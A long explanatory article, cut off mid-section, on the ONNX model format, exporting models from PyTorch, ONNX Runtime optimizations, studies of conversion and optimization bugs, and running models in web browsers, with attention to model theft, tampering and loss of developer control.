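# ONNX and portable AI models: theft, tampering and loss of control when models run in browsers and on other people's devices

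## What a trained model file contains, and what can go wrong once it is handed over

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open file format for trained neural networks. A developer can train a model in one program, save it as an ONNX file and run it in another program on a server, on a phone, or inside a web page on the visitor's own computer. Facebook and Microsoft introduced the format in September 2017, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it.

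Running a model on someone else's device means giving that person the model. This also applies to formats other than ONNX. The recipient can copy the file, edit it, or keep using it after its maker has found a fault and released a better version. For many models this does no harm. The risk depends on what the file contains and who ends up with it.

### Graph and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. *Enhancing the Interoperability between Deep Learning Frameworks by Model Conversion* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a function as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. Each node in this computational graph performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Each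 arrow carries a result, an array of numbers called a tensor, to a node that uses it. The arrows also determine the order of the operations, because an operation cannot run until its inputs are available.

Many nodes use weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, as well as the input. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced Google's software of that name, gives the small example ReLU(Wx + b). The graph multiplies the input x by a grid of weights W, adds a second set of learned numbers b, and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. W holds 784 × 100 numbers and b holds 100, so the graph has three operations and 78,500 learned numbers. Learned numbers typically far outnumber operations in this way. The graph of a large network may have thousands of operations, but nearly all of the file is weights.

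Training is the search for good weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far the answers are from the right ones, adjusts the weights a little and repeats this until the results are good enough. It then writes the graph and the weights to one or more files. Inference is the use of the finished model on new input, and it does not change the weights. Inference requires only the file and a program to run it, so anyone who obtains the file can use the model without the data, expertise and large amount of computing needed to train it.

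Developers often shrink the weights before sending them anywhere. A weight usually starts as a 32-bit number, and quantization stores it with fewer bits, commonly eight, which Microsoft recommends as a way to save memory and speed up inference. The 78,500 numbers above would go from 314,000 bytes to 78,500. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* gives the rule for getting the original values back:

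real value = scale × (stored value − zero point)

Suppose the weights in one part of a network run from −1.00 to 1.55. Eight bits can express the whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the scale, the size of one step, is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and the zero point, the stored number that stands for zero, is 100. A weight of 0.304 is stored as 130 and decoded as 0.01 × (130 − 100) = 0.30. Rounding can shift each weight by up to half a step, so the quantized model is a slightly different function from the one the developer trained.

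### Frameworks, runtimes and the formats before 2017

People build and train models in a framework, such as PyTorch, which came from Facebook, or Google's TensorFlow. A runtime only loads a finished model and executes it. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime is one example, and ONNX Runtime Web is its version for browsers. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) describes frameworks as tools for development and runtimes as tools for deployment. A researcher wants to change the model often, while a company with a finished product wants the same model to run cheaply and fast for months.

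By 2017 there were many frameworks and no agreed way to save a model. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that each framework represented models with its own building blocks, which did not always match those of other frameworks. Some of the mismatches it lists are tiny. For example, PyTorch has a single operation for log(1 + x), but several other frameworks lack it, so a converter has to replace it with an addition followed by a logarithm. Frameworks also ordered the dimensions of an image differently, and a converter that ignored this could apply the right weights to the wrong numbers. TensorFlow alone offered three ways of saving a model.

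Moving a model from research to a product therefore often meant rebuilding it. Quiñonero Candela (2017), in *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks*, mentions two workarounds. Some organisations made their researchers work in the production system, and others translated models by hand. Facebook had the same problem because its researchers used PyTorch and its products ran on another framework, Caffe2. Facebook's *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production*, from May 2018, says moving models between the two had been a "manual process, time-intensive, and error-prone". By then Caffe2 was running neural networks on more than a billion phones, so companies were already putting models on other people's devices.

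Developers had two other options. One was to ship the model with a copy of the whole software environment in which it had been trained, which the ONNX documentation says deployment usually required. The other was to use one framework for every purpose. Google did this with TensorFlow, after running separate systems for training and deployment had led to what Abadi and colleagues describe as significant maintenance burdens. This helped only those who used TensorFlow throughout.

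Direct converters between pairs of frameworks did exist, but connecting M formats to read with N formats to write takes M × N of them. With a shared intermediate format such as ONNX, M + N are enough. For eight frameworks and five runtimes, that means 13 converters instead of 40. The Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF), a rival from the industry consortium Khronos, had a narrower aim. Electronic Design's *A Standard Attempts to Cut Through Thicket of Neural Network Hardware* describes that aim as moving networks onto chips rather than between training frameworks.

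ONNX became more common than other conversion tools, at least among the 92 engineers Jajal and colleagues surveyed through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Thirty-nine used ONNX, fifteen used another conversion tool, and about two in five used none. Only 4% of those invited replied, so the figures are rough. The earlier variety of formats probably never did much to prevent copying, because most frameworks were free to download. Still, a common format removes whatever obstacle there was, because anyone who obtains an ONNX file can run it in many programs.

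### Who holds the model, and how much of it they can see

Several parties handle a shipped model. The developer trains it and decides to release it. A distributor, such as a model-sharing site, an app store or a web hosting company, passes the file on. The device owner controls the machine the model runs on, and the end user supplies the input and sees the result. The owner and user are often the same person, though not on a hospital computer or an employer's laptop. An attacker can be an outsider or any of these parties. For example, a user may want to steal from the developer, or a dishonest distributor may want to harm the user.

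Since roles overlap like this, it helps to classify people by their access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, classifies investigators this way because the same party may have different access in different incidents. The same applies to attackers. A person with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, while one with white-box access has the graph and the weights.

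If Delphi 2M, a model that learns from histories of disease, ran on a server, a visitor would type a medical history into the browser, and the server would run the model and send back an answer. With this kind of access, called black-box access, the visitor could try as many histories as the server allowed and record the answers, but would never receive the model's weights.

The model can also run without a server. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes how researchers converted the original Delphi 2M from PyTorch to ONNX and built a web page that runs it entirely in the visitor's browser. The page uses ONNX Runtime Web to fetch the ONNX file and run inference. The medical history stays on the visitor's computer, which improves privacy. But that computer needs every operation and weight to run the model, and because the visitor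 controls the computer, they have white-box access to the model.

Encrypting the connection doesn't stop visitors from copying the model, because it protects the file from eavesdroppers and the visitor is the intended recipient. The browser's sandbox doesn't stop them either, because it prevents a web page from reading the user's files but lets the user read the files the page downloads. Most visitors will never look at what their browser has downloaded, but any of them can, and one is enough to copy the model and share it. Researchers who want others to reuse their model may welcome this, but a company that sells access to its model will not.

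Some definitions of white-box access require more than possession of the model file. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts the ability to see gradients and to fine-tune the model (train it further) as white-box access. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one weight or input changed slightly. A file meant for inference does not normally include gradients, but its holder can compute them from the graph, the weights and some input. Abadi and colleagues explain that TensorFlow does this by working backwards through the graph from the output, adding the matching derivative at each operation and combining the derivatives by the chain rule. Converters can also turn an intermediate file back into a framework's own format, as Jajal and colleagues note, and training can resume from there.

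NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a stricter classification of attacks on machine learning. It reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and would class the visitor to a web page as "gray-box". The label matters little here, since the visitor can copy the model either way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* offers a more useful distinction, between studying a model closely and owning a copy. It describes an arrangement where outsiders can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. A web page that runs the model locally lets visitors both analyze and copy it.

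Keeping a model on a server protects it only partly. NIST lists model extraction, in which an attacker tries to learn about a model's workings, among the attacks open to someone who can only send queries. But those queries pass through the developer's machines, where the developer can count, record and refuse them. Developers seem aware of this difference. *A Comprehensive Study on Challenges in Deploying Deep Learning Based Software* (2020) sorted developers' questions about deployment by platform and found questions about model security only for phones and browsers. The ONNX Runtime guide for web developers recommends the browser for speed, privacy, lower server costs and offline use. It also gives two reasons to prefer a server: the model may be too large for weak hardware, or the developer may want to keep it off the user's device.

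### Theft, tampering and loss of control

Theft here means copying a model without the developer's permission. Visitors to a web page have permission to receive the first copy, but a competitor who extracts the file and builds a product on it does not have permission for that. The developer still has the model and may never learn of the copy. Copying a model with white-box access takes no more skill than saving a file, while a thief with black-box access has to reconstruct the model from its answers and usually gets an approximation.

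Tampering can change how a model behaves or what happens when someone opens its file. An attacker can change the model's behaviour by editing its weights or graph. Ordinary tools make this easy. For example, the ONNX documentation mentions a script that turns a graph into Python code, which a user can alter and run to produce a new graph. The most worrying result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. An attacker can also make the file dangerous to open without changing the model's answers. Pickle files, a Python format in which PyTorch users have long saved models, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded.

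The harm from tampering depends on who edits the file. A device owner who edits a model on their own laptop affects only that copy, which matters to the developer mainly when the model is meant to restrain the owner, as a content filter or age check is. A distributor who edits the file before passing it on affects everyone who downloads it, and they have no reason to suspect a change.

Loss of control is the developer's inability to update, limit, monitor or recall a model after shipping it. NIST groups attacks on predictive models under availability, integrity and privacy. Theft fits under privacy, which in NIST's usage includes the secrecy of the weights, and most tampering fits under integrity. Loss of control has no obvious place in that scheme because it needs no attacker. If a model on a server turns out to give dangerous advice, the developer can replace it, and the next user gets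 the new one. Once the model is a file on ten thousand computers, the developer can publish a correction but has to rely on users to install it. When a web page delivers the model, the developer can change the file that future visitors will download but not the copies that earlier visitors saved.

Monitoring is the hardest kind of control to restore once a model runs on other people's devices. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists the records that a company running somebody else's model can usually produce after an incident, including the inputs people sent and the logs of each inference. That company lacks the weights, whereas the developer of a model that runs on visitors' machines has the weights but none of the logs. The page could send the logs back, but then the inputs would leave the device, and keeping them there was one of the main reasons for running the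 model in the browser.

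## From 2017: how ONNX carries a model from one program to another

Facebook's PyTorch team wrote ONNX to get models out of PyTorch. The team first called it Toffee and renamed it in September 2017, the month it launched. IBM, Huawei, Intel, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm, most of which make chips, later declared their support. In November 2019 ONNX became a graduate project of the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, so its two founders no longer control the format alone.

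The ONNX project, which is separate from Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, publishes the format's specification, the operator definitions, and a software package for reading and checking files. According to ONNX (2026), the project's account of its own security, a maintainer must review every change to that package, and a specialist group must review changes that affect security. The specification leaves the design of runtimes open, so a runtime may step through the graph one node at a time, translate the whole graph into machine code, or be a piece of hardware.

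### Inside an ONNX file

An ONNX file uses Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, Google's binary format for structured data. A protobuf file is a series of numbered fields, and a separate schema gives the name and type of each number. *ONNX Format*, a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, reproduces the schema for an ONNX model: field 1 is the version of the file structure, field 7 is the graph, and field 8 lists the operator versions. Recording version 10 of the file structure takes two bytes. The first, 08, combines field number 1 with a code for "whole number", and the second, 0A, is 10 in hexadecimal. This encoding makes files compact, but the schema is public, so anyone can convert a file to readable text with the standard protobuf tool or see the graph as a diagram in a viewer such as Netron.

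An ONNX model consists of metadata and a graph. The metadata include the name of the tool that produced the file and the versions of the file structure and operators. Developers can also add a description, an author and a licence. A runtime uses the version numbers to check whether it can run the model. The author and licence are for people to read, and anyone who edits the file can change them.

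The graph has four main parts. Its inputs are the names, types and shapes of the arrays that the user must supply, and its outputs describe the results in the same way. Initializers are named arrays whose values come with the model. Exporters usually put the weights there. Nodes are the operations. Each node has the name of an operator and the names of the arrays it uses and produces. It may also have attributes, which are settings fixed when the developer builds the graph, such as how far a filter moves across an image at each step.

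The runtime works out how nodes connect by matching names, because the file doesn't list the connections separately. If one node produces an array named z and another uses z, the first is connected to the second. This only works if each array's name is unique, so the specification forbids two nodes from producing arrays with the same name. It also requires the nodes to be in an order where every array exists before a node uses it.

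Take y = ReLU(Wx + b) again, this time with only two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that training has produced these numbers:

W = [1, −2; 3, 0.5]  b = (0.5, −1)

The semicolon separates the two rows of W. The file has one graph input, x, and one graph output, y, each an array of two 32-bit numbers. W and b are initializers with six numbers between them, which take up 24 bytes. Three nodes do the calculation. For x = (1, 2), they produce the following values:

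| Operator | Inputs | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul | W, x | Wx | (−3, 4) |
| Add | Wx, b | z | (−2.5, 3) |
| Relu | z | y | (0, 3) |

The first entry of Wx is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −3, and the second is 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Adding b gives −2.5 and 3, and ReLU turns the −2.5 into 0. If someone changed the 0.5 in W to −5, the file would still be valid, but the second output for this input would be 0 instead of 3.

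ONNX models can repeat a step or choose between two calculations, even though their graphs have no cycles. They do this with operators such as Loop and If, whose attributes contain whole graphs. An If node holds two subgraphs, and the runtime executes one of them depending on a true-or-false input. The If is a single node in the main graph, so it adds no cycle. The subgraphs can use arrays from the surrounding graph by name.

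#### Operator versions and custom operators

Operators change as frameworks develop. Jajal and colleagues counted 18 versions of the standard operator set, or opset, by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates in total. An update should not affect existing models, because each model lists the opset version it uses and the runtime has to apply that version's definitions.

The version number can change what a model computes. Softmax, for example, is an operator that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1. If its input is an array of 2 × 3 × 4 numbers and the node has no further settings, Softmax treats each block of 12 numbers as one group in opset 11, but each row of four as a group in opset 13. If a tool raised the number in a file from 11 to 13 without adjusting the node, the model would compute something different, even though its weights were unchanged.

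A developer who needs an operation outside the standard set can define a function, which is a new operator written as a small graph of existing ones. Any runtime that supports those existing operators can run it, although the specification lets a runtime substitute its own, faster implementation. If existing operators are not enough, the developer can use a custom operator. The model file then contains the operator's name, its settings and an identifier for the organisation behind it, but not the code that does the calculation. The recipient has to install that code separately, and a runtime without it must reject the model, so custom operators make a model less portable.

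#### Weights in separate files

An ONNX file cannot be larger than 2 GB, which is enough for about 500 million weights at four bytes each. Many language models have billions, so ONNX allows large arrays to be stored in separate files, as "external data". For each of these arrays, the main file gives the external file's path, relative to the main file's location. It can also give the array's position and length in the external file, and that file's SHA-1 digest, a short fingerprint of its contents. Several arrays can share one external file.

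*torch.onnx*, the exporter that comes with PyTorch, writes weights to an external file by default, according to PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025). The developer then has a small file with the graph and a large one with nearly everything the network learned. The two have to stay together, and because the fingerprint is optional, a mix-up can go unnoticed. Weights from last month's training run usually have exactly the same shapes as this month's, so a runtime could load the old weights into the new graph without an error. (A malicious file path can do worse, by pointing outside the model's folder.)

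### Exporting a model from PyTorch

Jajal and colleagues divide a converter's work into five stages. The converter loads the model as a graph, replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators, optimizes the result, writes the file and checks it. One PyTorch operation may need several ONNX operators. For example, torch.max becomes ReduceMax and ArgMax.

Obtaining the graph is harder, because a PyTorch model is an ordinary Python program. It may include loops, if-statements and calls to other libraries, and an ONNX graph cannot contain Python code. PyTorch's older exporter usually dealt with this by tracing. It ran the model on an example input supplied by the developer and built the graph from the tensor operations it recorded.

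A trace contains only what happened for that one example. Suppose a model classifies photographs of skin, but its code first measures the average brightness and returns "cannot judge" if the photograph is too dark. A developer who traces this model with a bright photograph gets a graph containing the classifier but no test for darkness, so the exported model will classify even a black square. The exporter may print a warning during the trace, but whoever receives the file won't see it, and tests with bright photographs will all pass. If the developer had used a dark photograph, the exported model would answer "cannot judge" every time, which is at least easy to notice.

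The mistake matters for safety because developers often write checks and refusals as this kind of branch. In the example, tracing left the classifier intact but removed the check that stopped it from answering when it shouldn't.

PyTorch's newer exporter first appeared in PyTorch 2.1 and has been the default since version 2.9. It also traces the model, but it uses stand-in tensors that have a type and a shape but no numbers. When the code checks whether the photograph is darker than some limit, there is no number to compare, so the export normally stops with an error instead of producing a wrong graph that could reach users. The developer can then rewrite the branch with torch.cond, a PyTorch function that keeps both alternatives, and the exporter can translate it into an ONNX If node. The exporter also records which input shapes the graph is valid for.

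This protection depends on the exporter not falling back on weaker methods. An earlier version of PyTorch's documentation listed five strategies that the exporter would try in turn. The fourth gave up some guarantees about operations that depend on the data, with a warning, and the last was an old-style trace, which PyTorch called "the most unsound strategy". The September 2025 documentation lists only the stricter strategies. PyTorch can still use the older exporter if the new one fails, but only if developers switch that option on.

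Exporting can also go wrong for models without branches. The newer exporter fixes the input's dimensions to those of the example unless the developer marks them as variable, so a language model exported with a ten-token example may accept only ten tokens. It also writes any argument that isn't a tensor into the graph as a constant, so if a developer passes a sensitivity setting as a plain Python number, users of the exported model can't adjust it. The developer also has to take the model out of training mode before exporting it. Many networks use dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training and should do nothing afterwards. A model exported in training mode can still apply dropout when people use it.

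### What ONNX Runtime does with the file

When a program opens an ONNX model, ONNX Runtime first parses the file, turning the protobuf fields into a graph in memory and finding any external weights. It then checks whether it can run the graph. Every operator must be defined in the opsets that the model lists, and every array that a node uses must have a source. If a check fails, ONNX Runtime normally reports an error.

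These checks can show that a graph is well formed, but not that it is the graph the developer meant to ship. The traced skin model would pass them even though it lacks the darkness test. The ONNX project says that loading a model with its own package does not run the model checker, so developers must call it separately. Even then the checking is "best-effort", and a model that passes can still contain nodes that break the specification. The package also accepts and preserves fields it doesn't recognise, so that old software can read newer files.

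ONNX Runtime next optimizes the graph, replacing it with one that should give the same answers faster. The ONNX Runtime documentation sorts the changes into basic, extended and layout optimizations. Basic ones include constant folding, where the runtime calculates in advance any part of the graph that doesn't depend on the input, and the removal of nodes that have no effect. Extended optimizations merge several nodes into one, and layout optimizations rearrange numbers in memory to suit the processor. The runtime can do this each time it loads a model, or do it once and save the optimized graph to disk.

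Merging nodes can change the weights themselves. Many image networks follow a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image, with batch normalization, which rescales the result. If a convolution produces Wx + b, batch normalization turns it into

γ × (Wx + b − μ) / σ + β

where γ, μ, σ and β are fixed once training ends. An optimizer can get rid of the second step by changing the numbers in the first:

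new W = (γ / σ) × W  new b = (γ / σ) × (b − μ) + β

With γ = 2, σ = 4, μ = 1 and β = 3, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and a b of 7 becomes 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. The two versions are mathematically the same function, but their results on a computer may differ in the last digits, because a processor rounds after each operation and the two versions use different operations. In extreme cases, even the order of operations can change the answer substantially. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. If the processor subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1. Differences in real networks are usually much smaller.

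Mintlify's *Graph Optimizations* says that all optimizations "produce the same results while improving performance". Microsoft's ONNX Runtime page *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization* makes a narrower claim, that basic optimizations preserve a model's meaning "as a rule". The page also describes smaller builds of the runtime that leave out some or all of the optimizer, so the same original model may be optimized differently on a phone and on a server.

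ONNX Runtime also chooses where to run each node, using execution providers, which are interfaces to particular kinds of hardware. Mintlify lists, among others, one for ordinary processors, two for Nvidia's graphics cards and one for graphics hardware on Windows. The developer ranks the providers, and the runtime assigns each part of the graph to the first one that supports it, falling back on the ordinary processor. According to an older copy of ONNX Runtime's documentation, basic optimizations happen before this assignment and apply on any hardware, while extended ones happen afterwards and depend on the provider. A developer with an Nvidia card and a user with a cheap laptop can therefore open identical files but run different graphs.

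### Is it still the model the developer tested?

The ONNX specification treats an inference model as a function that should always give the same output for the same input, apart from any deliberate randomness. It does not guarantee that the function matches the original PyTorch program, or that two runtimes round numbers the same way. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how often these differences matter.

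#### Failures in conversion

In the survey by Jajal and colleagues, 32 of the 54 engineers who answered a question about problems with ONNX had run into them. Nineteen of the 32 mentioned crashes, and nineteen mentioned differences in performance between the original and converted models. To find out what goes wrong, the researchers then examined 200 bug reports that developers had closed after a fix, half about the PyTorch converter and half about the TensorFlow converter.

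The converter crashed in 112 of the 200 cases. In another 65, it produced a model that looked valid but computed the wrong thing. A crash is much safer, because it leaves no model to ship. Three quarters of all the failures came from the stage that replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators. Wrong models most often resulted from type errors, such as treating a decimal number as a whole number.

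Bug reports can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how likely one is for a given model. For that, Jajal and colleagues ran an experiment. They took 1,761 models from Hugging Face that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions and put each version through the matching converter. They also generated 3,544 artificial networks from random combinations of operators, to exercise cases that real models seldom reach. When a converted model loaded in ONNX Runtime, they gave it and the original the same inputs and compared the outputs. Adding the two converters together gives these totals:

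| Outcome | Real models | Artificial models |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in Hugging Face's own preparation step | 798 | does not apply |
| Failed in the converter | 85 | 802 |
| Converted but did not load | 46 | 1,498 |
| Ran, with different outputs | 20 | 320 |
| Ran, with matching outputs | 2,573 | 924 |

Fewer than 1% of the real models that ran gave different outputs, compared with about 26% of the artificial ones. The researchers counted outputs as different if any number was off by 10⁻⁷ or more, which is very strict. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are further apart than that, so a difference in the last binary digit is enough to count as a mismatch. Some of the 340 mismatches may never change an answer a user sees. NNSmith, the tool that generated the artificial networks, uses a tolerance ten thousand times looser. Jajal and colleagues point out that nobody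 has established how much error is acceptable.

The experiment suggests that conversion is more reliable for ordinary models than for unusual ones. No single operator explained the mismatches, since the networks that failed used nearly the same operators as those that worked. But 312 of the 320 mismatched artificial networks contained a sequence of operators that also appeared in another mismatched network and never in a correct one. The converters' own test suites covered very few of these sequences. Many people have already tested exporting standard image classifiers, while a developer with a new architecture may be the first to try a particular combination of operators. Standard architectures can still fail, however. Of the trained copies of T5, a widely used language model, 183 converted successfully and more than a hundred failed, and the researchers could not find out why.

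Larger changes to the ONNX standard did not clearly lead to more bugs. The size of a new opset correlated only weakly (0.34) with the number of failures reported after it. This evidence all dates from 2023 or earlier, before PyTorch made its newer exporter the default, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between common and unusual models is more likely to have lasted, because any converter has to handle more combinations of operators than its developers can test.

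#### Failures in optimization

Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, studied what happens after conversion. They tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool from the ONNX project that rewrites a model file before it is loaded. ONNX Runtime has a separate optimizer that does similar work. Their testing program, first named OODTE and later DiTOX, optimizes a model, runs the original and optimized versions on the same inputs, and compares the results. If it finds a difference or a crash, it applies each of the ONNX Optimizer's 47 kinds of change, or passes, separately to find the one responsible.

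The researchers tested the optimizer on 130 models from the ONNX project's own collection: 93 classifiers, 30 models that locate objects or outline regions in images, and seven that work with text. The image models processed 5,500 standard test photographs. With the optimizer's default settings, 12 models (9.2%) either crashed the optimizer or came out broken. With all 47 passes included, 31 models had these problems, but some of the extra passes have known limitations. The study found 15 bugs, 14 of them new.

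Twenty-eight of the 93 classifiers, or 30%, gave different results after optimization. It would be easy to take this as a loss of accuracy in 30% of classifiers, but the first choice never changed in any of them. Louloudakis and Rajan compared ranked lists of the most likely labels, using a measure named Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five labels make ten pairs. If two neighbouring labels swap places, nine pairs keep their order and one doesn't, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Anything below 1 counted as a difference. For most of the affected designs, the differences in the top ten labels were no more than 0.05%. For one version of ResNet50, a common image classifier, they were 2% in the top five and 13% in the top ten. A program that shows only the first label would have behaved the same in every test, but one that shows a doctor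 the five most likely diagnoses might not have.

Object detectors changed in a different way. Five of the 30 gave different results, and YOLOv3, which draws boxes around the objects it finds, changed the most. The researchers compared the boxes by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 100%, and YOLOv3's scored 84.81%. Moving a box sideways by about 8% of its width would lower the score by about as much. The model still found and named nearly all the same objects, so a test that only counted correct labels would have missed the change. The change might not matter in a photo album, but it could in a car that has to judge where a pedestrian is.

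Two faults caused the changed labels. First, the optimizer silently upgraded older models from version 3 of the file structure to version 4, which affected many models with opsets 7 to 9. About 41% of the models in the ONNX collection use those opsets. Second, when merging convolution with batch normalization, the optimizer sometimes inserted several new nodes that carried out the normalization as separate steps, instead of adjusting the convolution's weights as in the formulas above. Louloudakis and Rajan reported both faults, and the developers acknowledged them.

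Of the seven text models, only GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gave different output, in less than 0.001% of cases. This is mildly encouraging for language models, but the main reason is that few of the optimizer's passes apply to them, and seven is a small sample. The whole collection is also old, and none of its models uses an opset later than 12.

The study can't show whether ONNX Runtime's optimizer is reliable. Louloudakis and Rajan ran both versions of each model in ONNX Runtime, so a mistake that the runtime made in both wouldn't have appeared as a difference between them. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents OATEST, a tool aimed at this gap. It collects patterns from the tests that ONNX Runtime's developers wrote for their optimizer and uses them to build new graphs that are likely to trigger an optimization. Random graphs often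 don't trigger one, in which case they test very little of the optimizer.

#### Testing the file that users will run

A developer who has evaluated a model only in PyTorch has not evaluated the exported version that the product will run. Most exports will behave almost exactly like the original, but the developer can't tell in advance which ones won't. PyTorch's exporter has optimized models by default since version 2.7, but it runs the exported model in ONNX Runtime to verify it only if the developer turns that option on.

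Turning it on is worthwhile, but a comparison on the example inputs would not have caught the missing darkness test, because the traced model and the original agree on bright photographs. The test inputs have to include the rare cases the developer cares about, such as dark photographs, empty messages and requests the model should refuse. Neither Jajal and colleagues nor Louloudakis and Rajan measured refusals or similar safety behaviour, so there is little evidence about how well such behaviour survives export.

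Testing many ordinary inputs also helps, within limits. If a developer tries n random inputs and finds no difference, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of differences is below 3/n. For one classifier tested on 5,500 photographs, that limit is roughly one in 1,800. A rate just under it would be negligible in a hobby project, but a service that handles a million photographs a day could still give more than 500 changed answers in that time. The calculation also assumes that users' photographs resemble the test set, which an attacker's would not.

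Small numerical differences matter most near a boundary. Suppose an age check blocks anyone with a score below 0.5. A person who scores 0.5000001 in PyTorch and 0.4999999 in the exported model is allowed by the first and blocked by the second. Language models reach such boundaries often, because they choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the best two candidates can be nearly tied. Each choice depends on the text so far, so one different token may change everything that follows. The new text will usually be just as good, but the developer can't assume that the rate of harmful text found in a safety evaluation stays the same without measuring it again.

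The repeat evaluation should therefore use the final file, after quantization and any offline optimization, in the version of ONNX Runtime that will run it. It should also cover the main execution providers, because a result from an Nvidia card may not hold on a laptop's processor. A company can manage this if it controls the hardware. When the model goes to anyone who visits a web page, the developer can test only a few common devices.

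## From 2018: running models inside a web browser

Web pages run JavaScript, which is better suited to menus and forms than to the millions of multiplications in a neural network. *Moving Deep Learning into Web Browser* (2019) names ConvNetJS, which Andrej Karpathy presented in 2015, as the first JavaScript library for deep learning in browsers. Neural networks ran slowly in plain JavaScript. Timings in *TensorFlow.js* (2019), the paper on Google's browser version of TensorFlow, imply that MobileNet, a network designed for phones, took about three and a half seconds to classify one small photograph.

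Google released TensorFlow.js in 2018, and Microsoft followed later that year with ONNX.js, which ran ONNX files. Both could use the visitor's graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. TensorFlow.js classified one photograph in 5 milliseconds on a GTX 1080, an Nvidia gaming card, and in 49 milliseconds on the basic graphics built into an Intel processor. Even 49 milliseconds is fast enough for many web pages, and developers have since moved on to much larger models.

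### How a page reaches the processor

TensorFlow.js used the GPU through WebGL, a browser interface for drawing 3D graphics. WebGL has no general way to do calculations, so the library stored numbers as pixel colours in an image and had the GPU draw the answer. This workaround was slow, and the paper *TensorFlow.js* reports that WebGL was 3 to 10 times slower than CUDA, Nvidia's interface for calculation.

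WebAssembly is a compact, low-level code format that browsers run on the CPU at close to the speed of an installed program. Developers usually produce it by compiling code written in a language such as C++. In 2021 Microsoft compiled ONNX Runtime's CPU engine this way and released it as ONNX Runtime Web, which replaced ONNX.js. Because the engine is the same, the browser version can run every ONNX operator, while the WebGL backend released with it covered only some. In Microsoft's test, a newer MobileNet ran 3.4 times as fast with two threads and instructions that process several numbers at once.

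WebGPU is the successor to WebGL and lets a page use the GPU for general calculation as well as drawing. The page supplies small programs called shaders, written in the language WGSL, and the browser checks and translates them for the visitor's hardware. Microsoft added WebGPU to ONNX Runtime Web in 2024. On a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3060, WebGPU ran the encoder of Segment Anything, Meta's model for outlining objects in photographs, 19 times as fast as WebAssembly did. The decoder, which does the rest of the work, ran 3.8 times as fast.

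WebNN works at a higher level. The page describes a network as a graph of standard operations, and the browser passes the graph to the operating system's machine-learning software. That software may run it on the ordinary processor, the GPU or a chip made for neural networks. Hu (2024) says that switching an ONNX Runtime Web application to WebNN requires changing one line of code.

#### Browser support in late 2026

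WebGPU reached all the major browsers in 2025. *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers* (Beaufort, 2025) lists Chrome and Edge from version 113, Firefox from 141 and Safari from 26. At the time, Firefox supported it only on Windows and newer Macs, Safari only on that year's operating systems, and Linux support was unfinished. By November 2026, Web3D Survey's *WebGPU Browser Support and Adoption Statistics* showed working WebGPU in 81.5% of the reports it had collected. The share was 93% for Edge, 61% for Firefox and 19% for Linux computers. The reports may not represent all web users, but a page relying on WebGPU alone would probably fail for a sizeable minority.

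ONNX Runtime's support for WebGPU has lagged behind the browsers'. In September 2025, ONNX Runtime still labelled its WebGPU backend experimental and listed it only for Chrome and Edge, while WebAssembly worked in every browser on the list. A developer can therefore try WebGPU first and fall back to WebAssembly, but WebAssembly may be far too slow for a large model, as the Segment Anything figures show.

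WebNN is much less settled. In early 2026, W3C's *Updated Candidate Recommendation* was still inviting browser makers to implement the draft standard. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2025) announced a public trial in Chrome, where websites could register to turn WebNN on for their visitors. Google had planned the trial for Chrome 145, but serious bugs delayed it, and Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 146 beta* listed it in the next version. Microsoft scheduled the trial in Edge to end on 11 August 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was in favor of WebNN, and Apple had taken no public position. In March 2026, no browser had WebNN on by default, according to Web Platform DX's *WebNN*. A page that uses WebNN has to check whether the visitor's browser offers it and have another backend ready.

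### What happens when a page runs a model

When someone opens a web page that names the object in a photograph, for example, the browser first downloads the page's JavaScript and the runtime. ONNX Runtime provides one WebAssembly build for ordinary processors and another that adds WebGPU and WebNN. Developers can also compile a smaller build, but it accepts only models converted to ONNX Runtime's own format.

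The browser then downloads the model, which is often by far the largest file. Its approximate size is easy to calculate:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

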